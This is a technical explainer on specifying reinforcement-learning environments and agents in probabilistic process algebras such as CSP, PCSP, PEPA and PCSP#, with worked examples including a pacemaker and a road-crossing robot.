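# Specifying reinforcement-learning environments and agents with probabilistic process algebras, and what this can verify

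## What are process algebras and reinforcement learning?

A process algebra is a formal language for describing systems whose parts interact. Each description combines named events using a few operators (do this, then that; do one or the other; run these side by side), and the algebra has laws for showing that two descriptions are equivalent. The two classic process algebras are Tony Hoare's Communicating Sequential Processes (CSP) and Robin Milner's Calculus of Communicating Systems (CCS). Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward.

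CSP grew out of practical problems with operating systems and multi-tasking in the 1970s. It is relevant to reinforcement learning because a learning agent and its environment also form a system of interacting components. Verifying that system requires a precise description of what the environment can do and what the agent may do in it.

### Events, prefix and recursion

The basic unit of CSP is the event, a named, indivisible occurrence in which one or more processes take part. In *Concurrent and Real-time Systems*, Schneider (2000) describes a printer with two events, *accept* and *print*, and leaves out the printer's internal workings. A modeller has to choose the events first. In *The Theory and Practice of Concurrency*, Roscoe (1997) calls this perhaps the most important modelling decision, because it determines how much detail the model can hold.

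The smallest process, STOP, performs no events. If P is a process and *a* an event, the prefix *a* → P is the process that performs *a* and then behaves as P. Recursion, where a process's name turns up in its own definition, gives behaviour that can go on forever. This is already enough for a light switch, which Schneider writes in two lines:

```
LIGHT = on → ON
ON    = off → LIGHT
```

The meaning of these two lines is a small graph called a labelled transition system. Its nodes are the states of the process, and each arrow carries the event that moves the process from one state to the next:

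```
LIGHT --on-->  ON
ON    --off--> LIGHT
```

Every CSP operator has rules that determine which arrows it produces. The rule for prefix gives *a* → P a single arrow, labelled *a*, that leads to P. Software can therefore turn the text of a process into its graph automatically, as long as the number of states is finite. Even a process defined in a couple of lines, such as a counter with no upper limit, can have infinitely many states.

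### Two kinds of choice

CSP has separate operators for choices made by a process and choices made by its partner. In the external choice P □ Q, the first events of both P and Q are available, and the partner chooses between them by taking part in one. In the internal choice P ⊓ Q, the process itself decides whether to become P or Q. Schneider illustrates the difference with a showroom that advertises cars in any colour. The choice is external if the customer picks the colour and internal if the manufacturer does.

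The difference shows when the partner is ready for only one event. Take the two processes

```
(a → STOP) □ (b → STOP)
(a → STOP) ⊓ (b → STOP)
```

and a partner that can only perform *a*. The process with □ must go ahead with *a*. The process with ⊓ may have settled on *b* already, in which case nothing further happens. An external choice can also turn into an internal one by accident, if both branches start with the same event. Schneider's example is a passenger at a bus station who cannot read the numbers on the buses. Two buses are there to board, but the passenger no longer controls which route, or which fare, comes with the boarding.

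Internal choice can also leave a design decision open. A bus company that promises "the 37 or the 111" can run only the 111 and still keep its promise. Plain CSP does not assign probabilities to these choices. It represents a random number generator as an internal choice over all the numbers, which records that each number is possible but not how often it comes up. Probabilistic choice was added to the language later.

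### Parallel composition and hiding

When two processes run in parallel, each has a set of events. An event in both sets can happen only when both processes are ready for it, and it then happens once, as a joint event. All other events happen independently. Schneider models a parking-ticket machine by combining a process that repeats *cash* and *ticket* with one that repeats *cash* and *change*. Because they share *cash*, the ticket and the change come out in either order after each payment, and the machine takes no more cash until both are out.

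More than two processes can share an event, and any one of them can block it. Modellers can therefore conveniently add a rule to an existing system by writing it as another process and running it in parallel with the rest. Blocking also creates the best-known hazard of such systems, deadlock, in which no component can proceed because each is waiting for another. Roscoe's pantomime horse illustrates a milder problem. The front half can only nod until the horse has moved forwards, and the back half can only wag the tail until the horse has moved backwards. The horse nods and wags forever without moving, because any movement requires both halves.

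Faults like this are hard to find by inspection because the number of combined states grows exponentially with the number of components. Ten components with ten states each can have ten billion combined states.

Hiding, written P \ A, makes the events in the set A internal to P. They still happen, but each becomes an anonymous step, written τ, that no partner can see or prevent. Hiding lets a modeller describe a system by its outward behaviour and leave out the messages that its parts exchange. But hiding the first events of an external choice makes the choice internal, because nobody outside can influence it any more. A process whose events are all internal may also run forever without any further contact with the outside, a fault CSP users call divergence.

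CCS synchronises two processes through a handshake between an action and its matching co-action, whereas any number of processes can take part in a CSP event (Hatzel, Wagner and colleagues, 2015, *Encoding CSP into CCS*). CCS also has one choice operator where CSP has two, and it immediately turns each handshake into the invisible action τ. Ekembe Ngondi, Koutavas and Butterfield (2022) note in *From CCS to CSP* that CCS usually compares processes by bisimulation, which matches their transitions step by step, while CSP compares the sequences of events they can produce.

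### Traces and refinement

Those sequences are called traces. A trace is a record of the visible events in one run of a process, up to some moment. For the light switch,

```
traces(LIGHT) = { ⟨⟩, ⟨on⟩, ⟨on, off⟩, ⟨on, off, on⟩, … }
```

The set of traces always includes the empty trace ⟨⟩, since an observer may look before anything has happened. If it contains a trace, it also contains every prefix of that trace.

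Traces give a simple test of whether a system obeys a specification. The modeller writes a specification process, SPEC, whose traces are exactly the permitted behaviours. The system refines SPEC, in the sense of trace refinement, when it has no trace that SPEC lacks:

```
SPEC ⊑T SYSTEM   exactly when   traces(SYSTEM) ⊆ traces(SPEC)
```

Schneider gives a railway crossing as an example, with the requirement that the gate must not rise after a train enters the crossing and before it leaves. As a specification process, the requirement could look like this:

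```
SAFE = (raise → SAFE) □ (enter → leave → SAFE)
```

To check a model of the crossing, one hides every event except *raise*, *enter* and *leave* and compares the traces. Schneider's own model passes. A faulty controller fails, and its trace ⟨enter, raise⟩ shows the fault. FDR, the main refinement checker for CSP, does these comparisons automatically by exploring all the necessary states. When a check fails, the user can inspect the behaviour that caused the failure. Roscoe points out that if Q refines P, any system with Q as a component refines the same system with P in its place.

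Trace refinement can express safety properties, which require that nothing bad happens, and a finite trace is enough to expose a violation. Traces alone cannot enforce liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. The only trace of STOP is the empty one, which every specification allows, so STOP trace-refines every specification. A crossing that never lets a train through and never moves its gate satisfies SAFE, and a learning agent that does nothing passes any specification that consists only of a trace check. Traces are also not enough to distinguish P □ Q from P ⊓ Q, since the two have the same trace sets. CSP has richer models for these purposes, which also record the events that a process may refuse.

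### The learning loop

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as a sequence of steps. At step *t*, the agent observes the environment's state Sₜ and selects an action Aₜ. The environment then returns a number, the reward Rₜ₊₁, and moves to a new state Sₜ₊₁, where the next step begins.

The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it by five ingredients:

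- a set of states S;
- a set of actions A;
- a transition function P, where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*;
- a reward function R, which attaches a number to each such transition;
- a discount factor γ, which sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Real agents often observe only part of the state. The model is then a partially observable MDP, and the agent may need memory to act well.

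A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It can be deterministic, with one action for each state, or random, with π(a | s) giving the probability of taking action *a* in state *s*. The agent learns by searching for a policy that maximises the expected discounted return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. As *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes it, the agent does not know at first which actions bring reward, so it has to explore and learn from the rewards that follow. If the designer cares about something that has no effect on the reward, this objective does not favour policies that achieve it.

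### A fixed policy gives a Markov chain

An MDP leaves one thing open, namely which action comes next. Verification researchers call such an open choice nondeterminism, and they call a rule that settles it a scheduler, so a policy is one kind of scheduler. Once the policy is fixed, only chance remains. The result is a Markov chain, a model with states and transition probabilities and no decisions left to make. For a policy that looks only at the current state, the probability of moving from *s* to *s′* is

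```
P(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a)
```

The probability of moving to *s′* is the sum, over all actions, of the probability that the policy picks the action multiplied by the probability that the action leads to *s′*.

A small example from Kwiatkowska and Parker's tutorial *Advances in Probabilistic Model Checking* shows how a policy turns an MDP into a Markov chain. The only action in state s₀ leads to s₁, which has two actions. Action *b* leads back to s₀ with probability 0.7 and stays in s₁ with probability 0.3. Action *c* tosses a fair coin and leads to one of two final states, *heads* or *tails*. Suppose the policy picks each action in s₁ with probability 0.5. The chain then moves from s₁ to s₀ with probability 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, stays in s₁ with probability 0.15, and goes to *heads* and to *tails* with probability 0.25 each.

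If a policy's choice of action depends on the whole history, Kwiatkowska and Parker build the chain from histories instead of states, and the chain can be infinite even when the MDP is small. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) calls a chain that keeps the rewards a Markov reward process and requires that the policy not change while the process runs. The policy changes throughout training, and each change produces a different chain, so a result about one chain holds for one fixed version of the agent.

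### Temporal logic and model checking

Trace refinement determines whether a bad sequence of events is possible. In a probabilistic model, many bad sequences are possible, so it is more useful to know how probable they are. Temporal logic is a notation for statements about the order of events in time. In this notation, F *goal* means that the goal is eventually reached, G ¬*hazard* means that the hazard never occurs, and *a* U *b* means that *b* eventually holds and *a* holds until then. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) puts bounds on the probabilities of such statements. In a 2025 lecture, *Verified Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty*, Parker writes P≥0.99 [ G ¬hazard ] for the requirement that a robot avoids the hazard with probability at least 0.99. A probabilistic model checker takes a model and a PCTL formula and computes the answer from the whole model, whereas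 a simulation only estimates it from sample runs. For a finite Markov chain, the probability of eventually reaching a goal can be computed by solving a set of linear equations.

On an MDP with no fixed policy, a PCTL bound must hold for every possible policy, so the checker computes the lowest or highest probability that any policy can produce. In the coin example, the chain under the half-and-half policy reaches *heads* with probability 0.5, so the requirement P≥0.5 [ F heads ] holds. The requirement fails for the MDP as a whole, because a policy that always picks *b* never tosses the coin, so the minimum probability is 0. A guarantee for one trained agent is therefore much weaker than a guarantee for everything an agent could do in that environment. Parker warns that both guarantees depend on how accurate the model is.

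### Agent and environment as two processes

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines an interface as a set of actions and a set of observations. An agent is a function from the history to a probability distribution over actions, and an environment is a function from the history and the latest action to a distribution over observations. Neither has access to the other's internals. The process algebra CSP also describes components by what they do at an interface, and Roscoe observes that a process interacts with its environment in the same way as it interacts with another process, through events on which both agree.

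An agent and its environment can be modelled as two parallel processes that synchronise on observations and actions. (In CSP, "the environment" means whatever surrounds the process under discussion, so each of the two is the other's environment.) The actions available in a state form an external choice that the environment process offers and the agent resolves. An action that is impossible in some state is an event that the environment does not offer there. One run of the agent-environment loop becomes a trace, such as an observation, an action and another observation, and a specification process over the same events can define which runs the designer accepts.

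## How is probability added to a process algebra?

Randomised distributed systems contain both probabilistic and nondeterministic choices. For this reason, Kwiatkowska and Norman (1998), in *A Fully Abstract Metric-Space Denotational Semantics for Reactive Probabilistic Processes*, argue against replacing every internal choice in plain CSP with a probabilistic one, although that would be the simplest way to add probability. A probabilistic choice follows a given distribution, whereas a nondeterministic choice is made by a scheduler, which decides, for example, which of several independent components moves next. Nobody can say how often the scheduler will choose each option, so if a modeller invents probabilities for it, the results hold only for those probabilities.

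A Markov decision process needs both kinds too: probabilistic choice for its transitions and nondeterministic choice for its actions.

### A distribution over ordinary processes

Morgan, McIver and colleagues (2004), in *Refinement-oriented probability for CSP*, set out a language called PCSP, which dates from 1996. It keeps all the CSP operators, including both existing forms of choice, and adds a new one. The process A p⊕ B behaves like A with probability p and like B with probability 1 − p. Their first example is a coin:

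```
Flip = (h → STOP) 0.5⊕ (t → STOP)
```

Morgan and colleagues treat a PCSP process as a probability distribution over ordinary CSP processes. Flip is therefore h → STOP with probability 0.5 and t → STOP with probability 0.5, rather than a single process that starts by tossing a coin.

A general construction by Jones and Plotkin makes this work for infinitely many processes. A probabilistic process assigns a number between 0 and 1 to certain sets of ordinary processes. Each of these sets contains every refinement of its members and meets a further condition about limits. The empty set gets 0, the set of all processes gets 1, and the union of two sets gets the sum of their numbers minus the number for their overlap.

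The most useful of these sets consists of all refinements of a single process F. The number that A assigns to it is the probability that A meets the specification F. Refinement here also takes account of refused events and divergence, so it is stricter than trace refinement. For an ordinary process this probability is always 0 or 1. For a probabilistic choice it is a weighted average:

```
Pr(F ⊑ A p⊕ B) = p · Pr(F ⊑ A) + (1 − p) · Pr(F ⊑ B)
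```

Flip therefore meets the specification h → STOP with probability 0.5 and STOP with probability 0. It meets (h → STOP) ⊓ (t → STOP) with probability 1, because that specification allows either result. When the alphabet is finite, the probabilities with which a process meets *finite* specifications completely determine the process. A finite specification constrains the first n events and allows anything afterwards.

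### When does the coin fall?

In PCSP, probabilistic choice distributes through every other operator. For prefix and parallel composition this means

```
a → (B p⊕ C)  =  (a → B) p⊕ (a → C)
(A p⊕ B) ‖ C  =  (A ‖ C) p⊕ (B ‖ C)
```

An operator applied to a distribution over ordinary processes acts on each process separately and leaves the probabilities unchanged. All the probabilistic choices in a process without recursion can therefore move to the front, which leaves a single distribution over ordinary processes. For example, (P 0.5⊕ Q) ‖ (R 0.3⊕ S) is P ‖ R with probability 0.15, P ‖ S with 0.35, Q ‖ R with 0.15 and Q ‖ S with 0.35.

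In the first equation above, the probabilistic choice seems to happen after *a* on the left and before *a* on the right. Morgan and colleagues defend the equality with an example about scratch cards. A manufacturer could give every card its own random prize, so that chance enters as late as possible, when the customer rubs a window. Or the manufacturer could print two kinds of card, one with a prize under every window and one with no prizes, so that chance enters at the factory. A customer who may rub only one window per card cannot tell the two schemes apart.

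Internal choice upsets this picture, because whatever resolves it may already know how the coin fell. The distribution law gives

```
A ⊓ (B p⊕ C)  =  (A ⊓ B) p⊕ (A ⊓ C)
```

and on the right the ⊓ comes after the coin. The consequences for a learning agent can be worked out from a guessing game. Suppose that the environment is Flip and that the agent, whose policy is still open, is (h → STOP) ⊓ (t → STOP). The two synchronise on both events, so a wrong guess means deadlock. Moving the coin to the front gives

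```
((h → STOP) ⊓ STOP) 0.5⊕ ((t → STOP) ⊓ STOP)
```

and both branches allow deadlock, so the guaranteed probability of a correct guess is 0. Yet any real policy that cannot see the coin guesses correctly half the time. In an MDP, the transition probabilities apply after the policy has chosen its action, so a policy can exploit a coin toss only if the result is already part of the state it observes. A modeller who writes undecided actions with PCSP's ⊓ can therefore get bounds that are much too pessimistic.

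Morgan and colleagues recognised this problem and proposed another operator, *indifferent* nondeterminism, whose outcome is fixed when the process is built, before any probabilistic choice is made. In the guessing game, it would give a success rate of one half. They reserved judgement on how useful the operator would be.

### Which laws survive

An ordinary CSP law carries over to PCSP if each side uses each process variable only once. Parallel composition and both of the old choices are still commutative and associative, A □ STOP is still A, and the basic laws for hiding still hold. Laws that repeat a variable can fail. The best-known casualty is idempotence, the law that A ⊓ A = A. Let A be (a → STOP) 0.5⊕ (b → STOP). The two copies of A in A ⊓ A toss separate coins, which gives

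```
a → STOP                    with probability 0.25
(a → STOP) ⊓ (b → STOP)     with probability 0.5
b → STOP                    with probability 0.25
```

A performs *a* with probability 0.5. A ⊓ A guarantees *a* only with probability 0.25, but the observed frequency could be as high as 0.75, depending on how ⊓ is resolved when only one of the two copies of A chooses *a*.

The same doubling affects the law that turns a parallel composition into a choice between its possible first events:

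```
(a → P) ‖ (b → Q)  =  a → (P ‖ (b → Q))  □  b → ((a → P) ‖ Q)
```

Here *a* and *b* are events that need no synchronisation. P and Q each occur once on the left and twice on the right, so the law fails if they are probabilistic, though it still holds for ordinary processes.

This can happen even when the modeller writes nothing twice. Morgan and colleagues describe a buffer that reads a bit and passes it on correctly with probability p. Plain CSP treats "read a bit" as shorthand for an external choice between reading 0 and reading 1, and each branch then has its own coin. The buffer meets the specification "the output equals the input" with probability p², because both coins have to come up right, including the one for the input that was not supplied. Someone who feeds in only zeros still sees the correct output with probability p² + p(1 − p) = p. Morgan and colleagues recover p by adding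 variables to the semantics, so that the buffer has a single coin for both inputs. For other laws, they mark repeated names as references to a single copy of a process.

The surviving laws are enough for some useful proofs. In one example, a sender keeps retransmitting a message over a link that loses each transmission with probability p, until an acknowledgement arrives. Hiding the internal events gives an equation of the form P = P p⊕ (deliver → Q). If p is less than 1, this simplifies by arithmetic to P = deliver → Q, so the unreliable link and its protocol behave exactly like a reliable buffer that holds one message.

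### Processes as probabilities on traces

*Probabilistic communicating processes* (Seidel, 1995) instead replaces internal choice with probabilistic choice. In its first model, a process is a probability measure on infinite traces, and a run that stops is extended with an infinite sequence of invisible steps. This makes long-run behaviour easy to calculate. For example, if two processes each toss a fair coin repeatedly and must agree on every result to continue, they deadlock after exactly k joint steps with probability (1/2)^(k+1). These probabilities add up to 1, so the processes eventually deadlock with probability 1.

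In this model a process chooses its events without regard to what its partner offers. The model therefore has no external choice, so it cannot describe an environment that waits for an agent to pick an action. Parallel processes must also synchronise on every event. For every sequence of events that the partner might offer, Seidel's second model gives a conditional probability measure on what the process does. This allows external choice and ordinary parallel composition, but Seidel could not define hiding in this model. The two branches of an external choice must also start with different events, because the model cannot represent the nondeterministic choice that would arise if they started with the same one.

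Seidel connects the two models by showing that if a process's partner never blocks it and resolves every external choice, the combined system is a plain probability measure again. This connection also applies to trained agents. She uses it for a ring of processes that pass a token around, where faulty starting states can contain several tokens. Once the ring is closed to outside influence, its rounds form a finite Markov chain. States with exactly one token lead only to other states with one token, and with probability 1 the chain eventually leaves all other states for good, so the surplus tokens disappear.

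### Reactive and generative models

The difference between Seidel's two models is related to a distinction that van Glabbeek, Steffen and colleagues draw in *Reactive, Generative, and Stratified Models of Probabilistic Processes*. In a *reactive* model, the environment chooses the action and chance then selects the next state, so the probabilities add up to 1 separately for each action. In a *generative* model, the process draws both the action and the next state at random, so the probabilities of all transitions from a state add up to 1.

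An MDP is reactive, since P(s′ | s, a) sums to 1 for each action *a*. Kwiatkowska and Norman build their version of CSP on a slightly more general reactive model. In each state, a scheduler picks a menu of actions, the partner picks an action from the menu, and the process then moves to a state drawn from that action's distribution. With only one menu per state, this is an MDP without rewards. Their syntax always places probabilistic choice after an action, as in *a*.(0.7.F + 0.3.G).

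Kwiatkowska and Norman's theory also keeps an internal choice E ⊓ E equivalent to E, which PCSP does not. In their theory, the worst-case probability that E ⊓ F passes a test is the smaller of the probabilities for E and F, whereas PCSP multiplies the two. The tradeoff is that their theory does not cover hiding, or parallel composition in which components can move independently.

A policy turns a reactive model into a generative one. In state s₁ of the coin MDP described earlier, a policy that picks *b* with probability 0.2 and *c* with probability 0.8 changes the numbers as follows:

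| Transition from s₁ | Reactive (MDP) | Generative (policy fixed) |
|---|---|---|
| *b* to s₀ | 0.7 | 0.14 |
| *b* to s₁ | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| *c* to *heads* | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| *c* to *tails* | 0.5 | 0.40 |

Each entry in the last column is π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a), and the column adds up to 1. Ignoring the action labels gives the Markov chain of the policy. Dividing each entry by the total for its action recovers the reactive probabilities (0.14 / 0.2 = 0.7), except for actions the policy never picks, whose probabilities are lost.

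An agent with a random policy is a generative process, and its environment is a reactive one. In *Discrete time generative–reactive probabilistic processes with different advancing speeds*, Bravetti and Aldini define a variant of CSP whose parallel operator synchronises processes using a mixture of the two models.

### Generative processes in parallel

Two generative processes, such as two agents that each have a random policy, are harder to combine. Each has a complete distribution over its own next events, but the two distributions don't determine which process moves first. D'Argenio, Hermanns and Katoen study this problem for CCS and CSP in *On Generative Parallel Composition*.

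Suppose that Q picks *a* or *b* and R picks *a* or *c*, each with probability 1/2, and that they must synchronise on *a*. There are four cases:

| Q picks | R picks | What can happen next | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | *a* | *a*, jointly | 1/4 |
| *a* | *c* | *c*, since *a* needs both | 1/4 |
| *b* | *a* | *b*, since *a* needs both | 1/4 |
| *b* | *c* | *b* or *c* | 1/4 for the two together |

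The last row has a total probability, but no rule for dividing it between *b* and *c*. D'Argenio and colleagues call such a group of transitions a bundle. They argue that a good parallel operator should settle the order within each bundle and change nothing else. They call an operator *respectful* if the probabilities within each bundle still add up to the bundle's total, and *stochastic* if this holds once any probability of deadlock has been shared out among the events that remain possible.

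This sharing out is called normalisation. Suppose a process picks *a* with probability 1/2 and *b* and *c* with probability 1/4 each, and *c* is forbidden. The process picks again whenever it picks *c*, so the probability of *a* is 1/2 + 1/4 · 1/2 + (1/4)² · 1/2 + …, which is 2/3. Dividing 1/2 by 3/4, the total probability of *a* and *b*, gives the same answer.

Their operator for CSP has one extra parameter, the probability that the left-hand process goes first when both are about to move independently. When this parameter is 0.6, the probabilities in the example are 0.25 for *a*, 0.25 + 0.6 · 0.25 = 0.4 for *b*, and 0.35 for *c*. The CCS operator has a second parameter, because CCS processes that could synchronise can also move separately, and this parameter determines how often they move separately.

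The CCS operator meets both criteria, as does the older approach in which all processes move in lockstep. The CSP operator is stochastic but not respectful, because it normalises at each step, and D'Argenio and colleagues conjecture that no operator of this CSP type can be both. Three earlier calculi meet neither criterion, and in two of them the probability of an independent move can become arbitrarily small without justification. The choice of parallel operator is therefore a modelling assumption that affects the results when a model contains several random agents.

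### Rates and races

Processes can also race to decide which moves first. Stochastic process algebras give every action a random duration, and the action with the shortest duration happens. The best-known is the Performance Evaluation Process Algebra (PEPA), which Jane Hillston developed at the University of Edinburgh between 1991 and 1994. *Roadmap Document on Stochastic Analysis* (Nielsen, Nielson and colleagues, 2012) gives its syntax and rules. The prefix (a, r).P performs *a* at rate r and then behaves as P. The duration of *a* is exponentially distributed with mean 1/r, so the probability that *a* is still unfinished after time t is e^(−rt).

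Consider a delivery robot that waits for a request or for its battery to run out, with rates per hour:

```
Idle = (request, 3).Busy + (flat, 1).Dead
```

The robot is still idle after time t only if neither event has happened, which has probability e^(−3t) · e^(−t) = e^(−4t). The waiting time is therefore exponential as well, with rate 3 + 1 = 4 and a mean of 15 minutes. For the request to win, it must arrive at some time t while the battery still holds:

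```
Pr(request first) = ∫₀^∞ 3e^(−3t) · e^(−t) dt = 3/4
```

In general, the rate of leaving a state is the sum of the rates of its possible actions, and each action happens first with probability proportional to its rate. The result is a continuous-time Markov chain, in which the process spends an exponentially distributed time in each state before it jumps. Modellers write such a chain as a matrix of rates. The row for Idle has 3 in the column for Busy, 1 in the column for Dead and −4 on the diagonal, so that the row sums to zero.

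Exponential durations are memoryless. If the robot has waited ten minutes, its remaining wait has the same distribution as at the start, so the model does not need to record how long each action has been running.

Synchronisation is more controversial. PEPA runs a shared action at the speed of the slower partner, using the smaller of the two partners' total rates for that action. If both have rate 1 per hour, PEPA gives the joint action rate 1 and a mean duration of one hour. But if both partners have to finish, the mean is 1.5 hours and the duration is no longer exponential. Critics of PEPA object to this inaccuracy, while its defenders accept it because Markov chains are much easier to compute with. A rival formalism, Interactive Markov Chains, separates delays from actions, which take no time. It gets the duration right but needs many more states, and it can leave some choices nondeterministic.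 This nondeterminism is useful for learning problems because it can leave choices for the agent to make. In PEPA, a race between actions settles every choice, so a model can only describe an agent whose policy is already fixed. According to Nielsen and colleagues, Interactive Markov Chains are as expressive as continuous-time MDPs.

These languages are more alike than their notations suggest. Bernardo, De Nicola and Loreti (2011), in *Uniform Labeled Transition Systems for Nondeterministic, Probabilistic, and Stochastic Process Calculi*, define a plain, a probabilistic and a timed version of a small CSP-like language in one format, called ULTRAS. In this format, a state and an action lead to a function that assigns a value to every possible next state. The values are true or false for plain CSP, probabilities for the probabilistic version, and rates for the timed version, PEPA. To combine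 the two sides of a choice, the plain version uses logical "or", the probabilistic version takes a weighted average and normalises it, and PEPA adds the rates. None of the three versions combines nondeterminism with probabilities or rates, so none is a language for MDPs.

### When a learning problem needs rates

A finite continuous-time Markov chain is an ordinary Markov chain with an exponential waiting time added to each state. Without the waiting times, the robot moves from Idle to Busy with probability 3/4 and to Dead with probability 1/4. Raising the rates a hundredfold, to 300 and 100, would shorten the average wait but leave these probabilities unchanged. Probabilities are therefore enough when rewards and requirements depend only on which events happen and in what order, as in board games or the requirement that a robot reaches its goal without entering a hazard.

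Rates matter when the result depends on elapsed time, as with a requirement such as "serve the request within ten minutes", rewards that build up per hour, or discounting by time. If a reward loses value as e^(−βt), a state with total rate Λ multiplies the expected value of what follows by Λ/(Λ + β). With β = 1 per hour, this factor is 0.8 for the robot above and about 0.998 for the faster one. A single discount factor γ per step cannot represent both robots, or even one chain whose states have different total rates.

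Many control problems involve time but do not need rates. If an agent acts at fixed intervals, say every 50 milliseconds, a deadline is just a number of steps, and an ordinary MDP can express it. Rates are a better fit when events arrive at irregular times from several independent sources, like the requests and battery failures above. Even then, the delays should be roughly exponentially distributed. A single rate poorly describes a machine that always takes exactly two minutes, so a modeller would have to approximate that delay with a chain of shorter exponential stages, which adds states.

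## How is a learning environment written as a process?

PCSP# is a version of CSP whose models a computer can turn directly into Markov decision processes. Sun, Song and Liu (2010), in *Model Checking Hierarchical Probabilistic Systems*, introduced it for the Process Analysis Toolkit (PAT), a model checker for languages based on CSP. A PCSP# model consists of global variables, their initial values and a process. The process can use the CSP operators described so far, together with these:

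- Skip terminates successfully.
- a{program} → P performs the event *a*, runs a short program that updates the variables in the same step, and then behaves as P.
- if b then P else Q tests a condition on the variables.
- P ; Q behaves as P until P terminates, and then as Q.
- P ||| Q runs P and Q side by side without joint events.
- pcase {d₀ : P₀; …; dₖ : Pₖ} behaves as Pᵢ with probability dᵢ.

The numbers in a pcase are probabilities that add up to 1. *PCSP# Denotational Semantics with an Application in Sports Analytics* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) instead uses whole-number weights and divides each weight by the total. In its semantics, pcase choices and events with attached programs never synchronise with another process. If two processes must share an event that leads to a change in a variable, the model therefore needs a shared event followed by a separate event that updates the variable.

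### From a term to an MDP

A state of the MDP is a pair (V, P), where V holds the current values of the variables and P is the process still to be run. Two firing rules produce the transitions:

```
If (V, P) --e--> (V′, P′) without pcase,
then (V, P) --e--> { (V′, P′) with probability 1 }

(V, pcase {d₀ : P₀; …; dₖ : Pₖ}) --τ--> { (V, Pᵢ) with probability dᵢ }
```

The first rule keeps every ordinary step and gives its result probability 1. The second gives pcase an invisible step with a random result. For example, the term

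```
go → pcase { 0.9 : arrive → Stop; 0.1 : slip → Stop }
```

has one transition labelled *go*, followed by a τ step that leads to *arrive* → Stop with probability 0.9 and to *slip* → Stop with probability 0.1. Unlike in the usual definition of an MDP, one state and one event can have several distributions. That happens when two branches of a choice start with the same event, and the scheduler then chooses between the distributions as well.

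A pcase takes effect only when the process reaches it. Unlike a probabilistic choice in PCSP, it cannot move to the front of a process, so in the example nobody can know before the robot goes whether it will slip. But the scheduler has access to the whole history and controls the order in which parallel processes move. In the guessing game from the previous section, it could let the coin fall first and then make the agent guess wrong every time.

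The MDP is finite only if the variables have finite ranges and the process can turn into only finitely many terms. Sun and colleagues also give each deadlocked state a transition back to itself, which does not change the probabilities the checker computes.

### A heart and its pacemaker

Sun and colleagues illustrate the language with a pacemaker that watches for missing heartbeats and supplies them. With shorter event names, and with one branch abbreviated, their model is:

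```
Heart  = pcase { pA          : missA → pulseV → Heart
                 pV          : pulseA → missV → Heart
                 1 − pA − pV : pulseA → pulseV → Heart }

Pacing = (pulseA → Pacing) □ (pulseV → Pacing)
       □ (missA → add{count++} → pcase { 99.54 : paceA{count−−} → Pacing

0.46 : Pacing })
       □ (missV → … the same, with paceV …)

System = (Heart ‖ Pacing) \ {missA, missV}
```

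A normal beat consists of a pulse in the atrium and then one in the ventricle. The patient's heart skips the first with probability pA and the second with probability pV. If it skips the first, the heart and the pacemaker both take part in *missA*, and the pacemaker adds 1 to *count*. With probability 0.9954, the pacemaker then supplies the missing pulse and subtracts 1. With probability 0.0046, a published malfunction rate, it does nothing, and *count* stays one higher. The heart cannot produce its next pulse in the meantime, because the pacemaker has to take part in that event too. If 10% of beats lack a pulse, the pacemaker fails to replace one in 0.046% of all beats.

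Here, Heart is the environment and Pacing is an agent with a fixed policy. The scheduler has almost no choices to make. After a missing ventricular pulse, it can put the heart's next random step before or after the pacemaker's response, but the order does not affect the pulses. To let the agent learn when to pace, a modeller would replace the pacemaker's fixed response with a choice between pacing and not pacing.

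### A robot that crosses a road

A robot crossing a road is a small example with the features of a typical learning problem. In each round, a car is present with probability 0.2, and the robot's sensor gives the wrong reading with probability 0.05. The robot then goes or waits. If it goes while a car is present, it crashes, and if it goes on a clear road, it gets across. If it waits, a new round begins.

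```
Road  = pcase { 0.76 : seeClear → Clear
                0.04 : seeCar   → Clear
                0.19 : seeCar   → Car
                0.01 : seeClear → Car };

Clear = (go → crossed → Stop) □ (wait → Road);
Car   = (go → crash   → Stop) □ (wait → Road);

Robot    = (seeClear → SawClear) □ (seeCar → SawCar);
SawClear = (go → Stop) □ (wait → Robot);
SawCar   = (go → Stop) □ (wait → Robot);

System = Road ‖ Robot;
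```

Each of the four probabilities is a product. For instance, the probability that the road is clear and the sensor reads it correctly is 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, and the probability that a car is present but the sensor misses it is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01.

The MDP starts with a τ step to one of four states. A reading follows with probability 1, and the robot can then choose *go* or *wait*. The two processes share the readings and the actions, while Road performs *crossed* and *crash* without the robot. One possible trace is ⟨seeCar, wait, seeClear, go, crossed⟩.

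Robot leaves its decisions open, so the scheduler makes them. A trained policy replaces it with a process that has no open decisions, such as one that trusts its sensor:

```
Trusting = (seeClear → go → Stop) □ (seeCar → wait → Trusting)
```

A random policy has a pcase after the sensor reading, for example with weight 90 for waiting and 10 for going. As a simplification, the model draws the traffic and the sensor error afresh each round. A modeller could write the traffic and the sensor as separate processes and hide the event that connects them. The probabilities would be the same, and modelling a better sensor would mean changing only one process.

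### Matching learning notions to constructs

| Learning notion | Process construct | Crossing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | a process | Road |
| Observation | a shared event that the environment selects | *seeClear*, *seeCar* |
| Action | a shared event that the agent selects | *go*, *wait* |
| Transition probabilities | pcase | 0.76, 0.04, 0.19, 0.01 |
| Hidden state | differences that no shared event reveals | Clear or Car |
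| End of an episode | Stop, or Skip if another episode follows | after *crossed* or *crash* |
| Several agents | further processes in parallel | a second robot |
| Reward | a number attached to an event or state | for example, on *crossed* |

CSP treats observations and actions alike, as events that two processes share, so the modeller has to make sure that the right process chooses each one. If the robot process takes part in *seeCar* but at some point does not offer it, the sensor cannot report a car and the whole model stops. The model might then contain no crashes, even though a real car would keep coming whether or not the robot looked. An agent process must therefore accept every observation the environment can produce. *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this mistake by using stochastic Moore machines, in which actions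 are always inputs to the environment and observations are always outputs.

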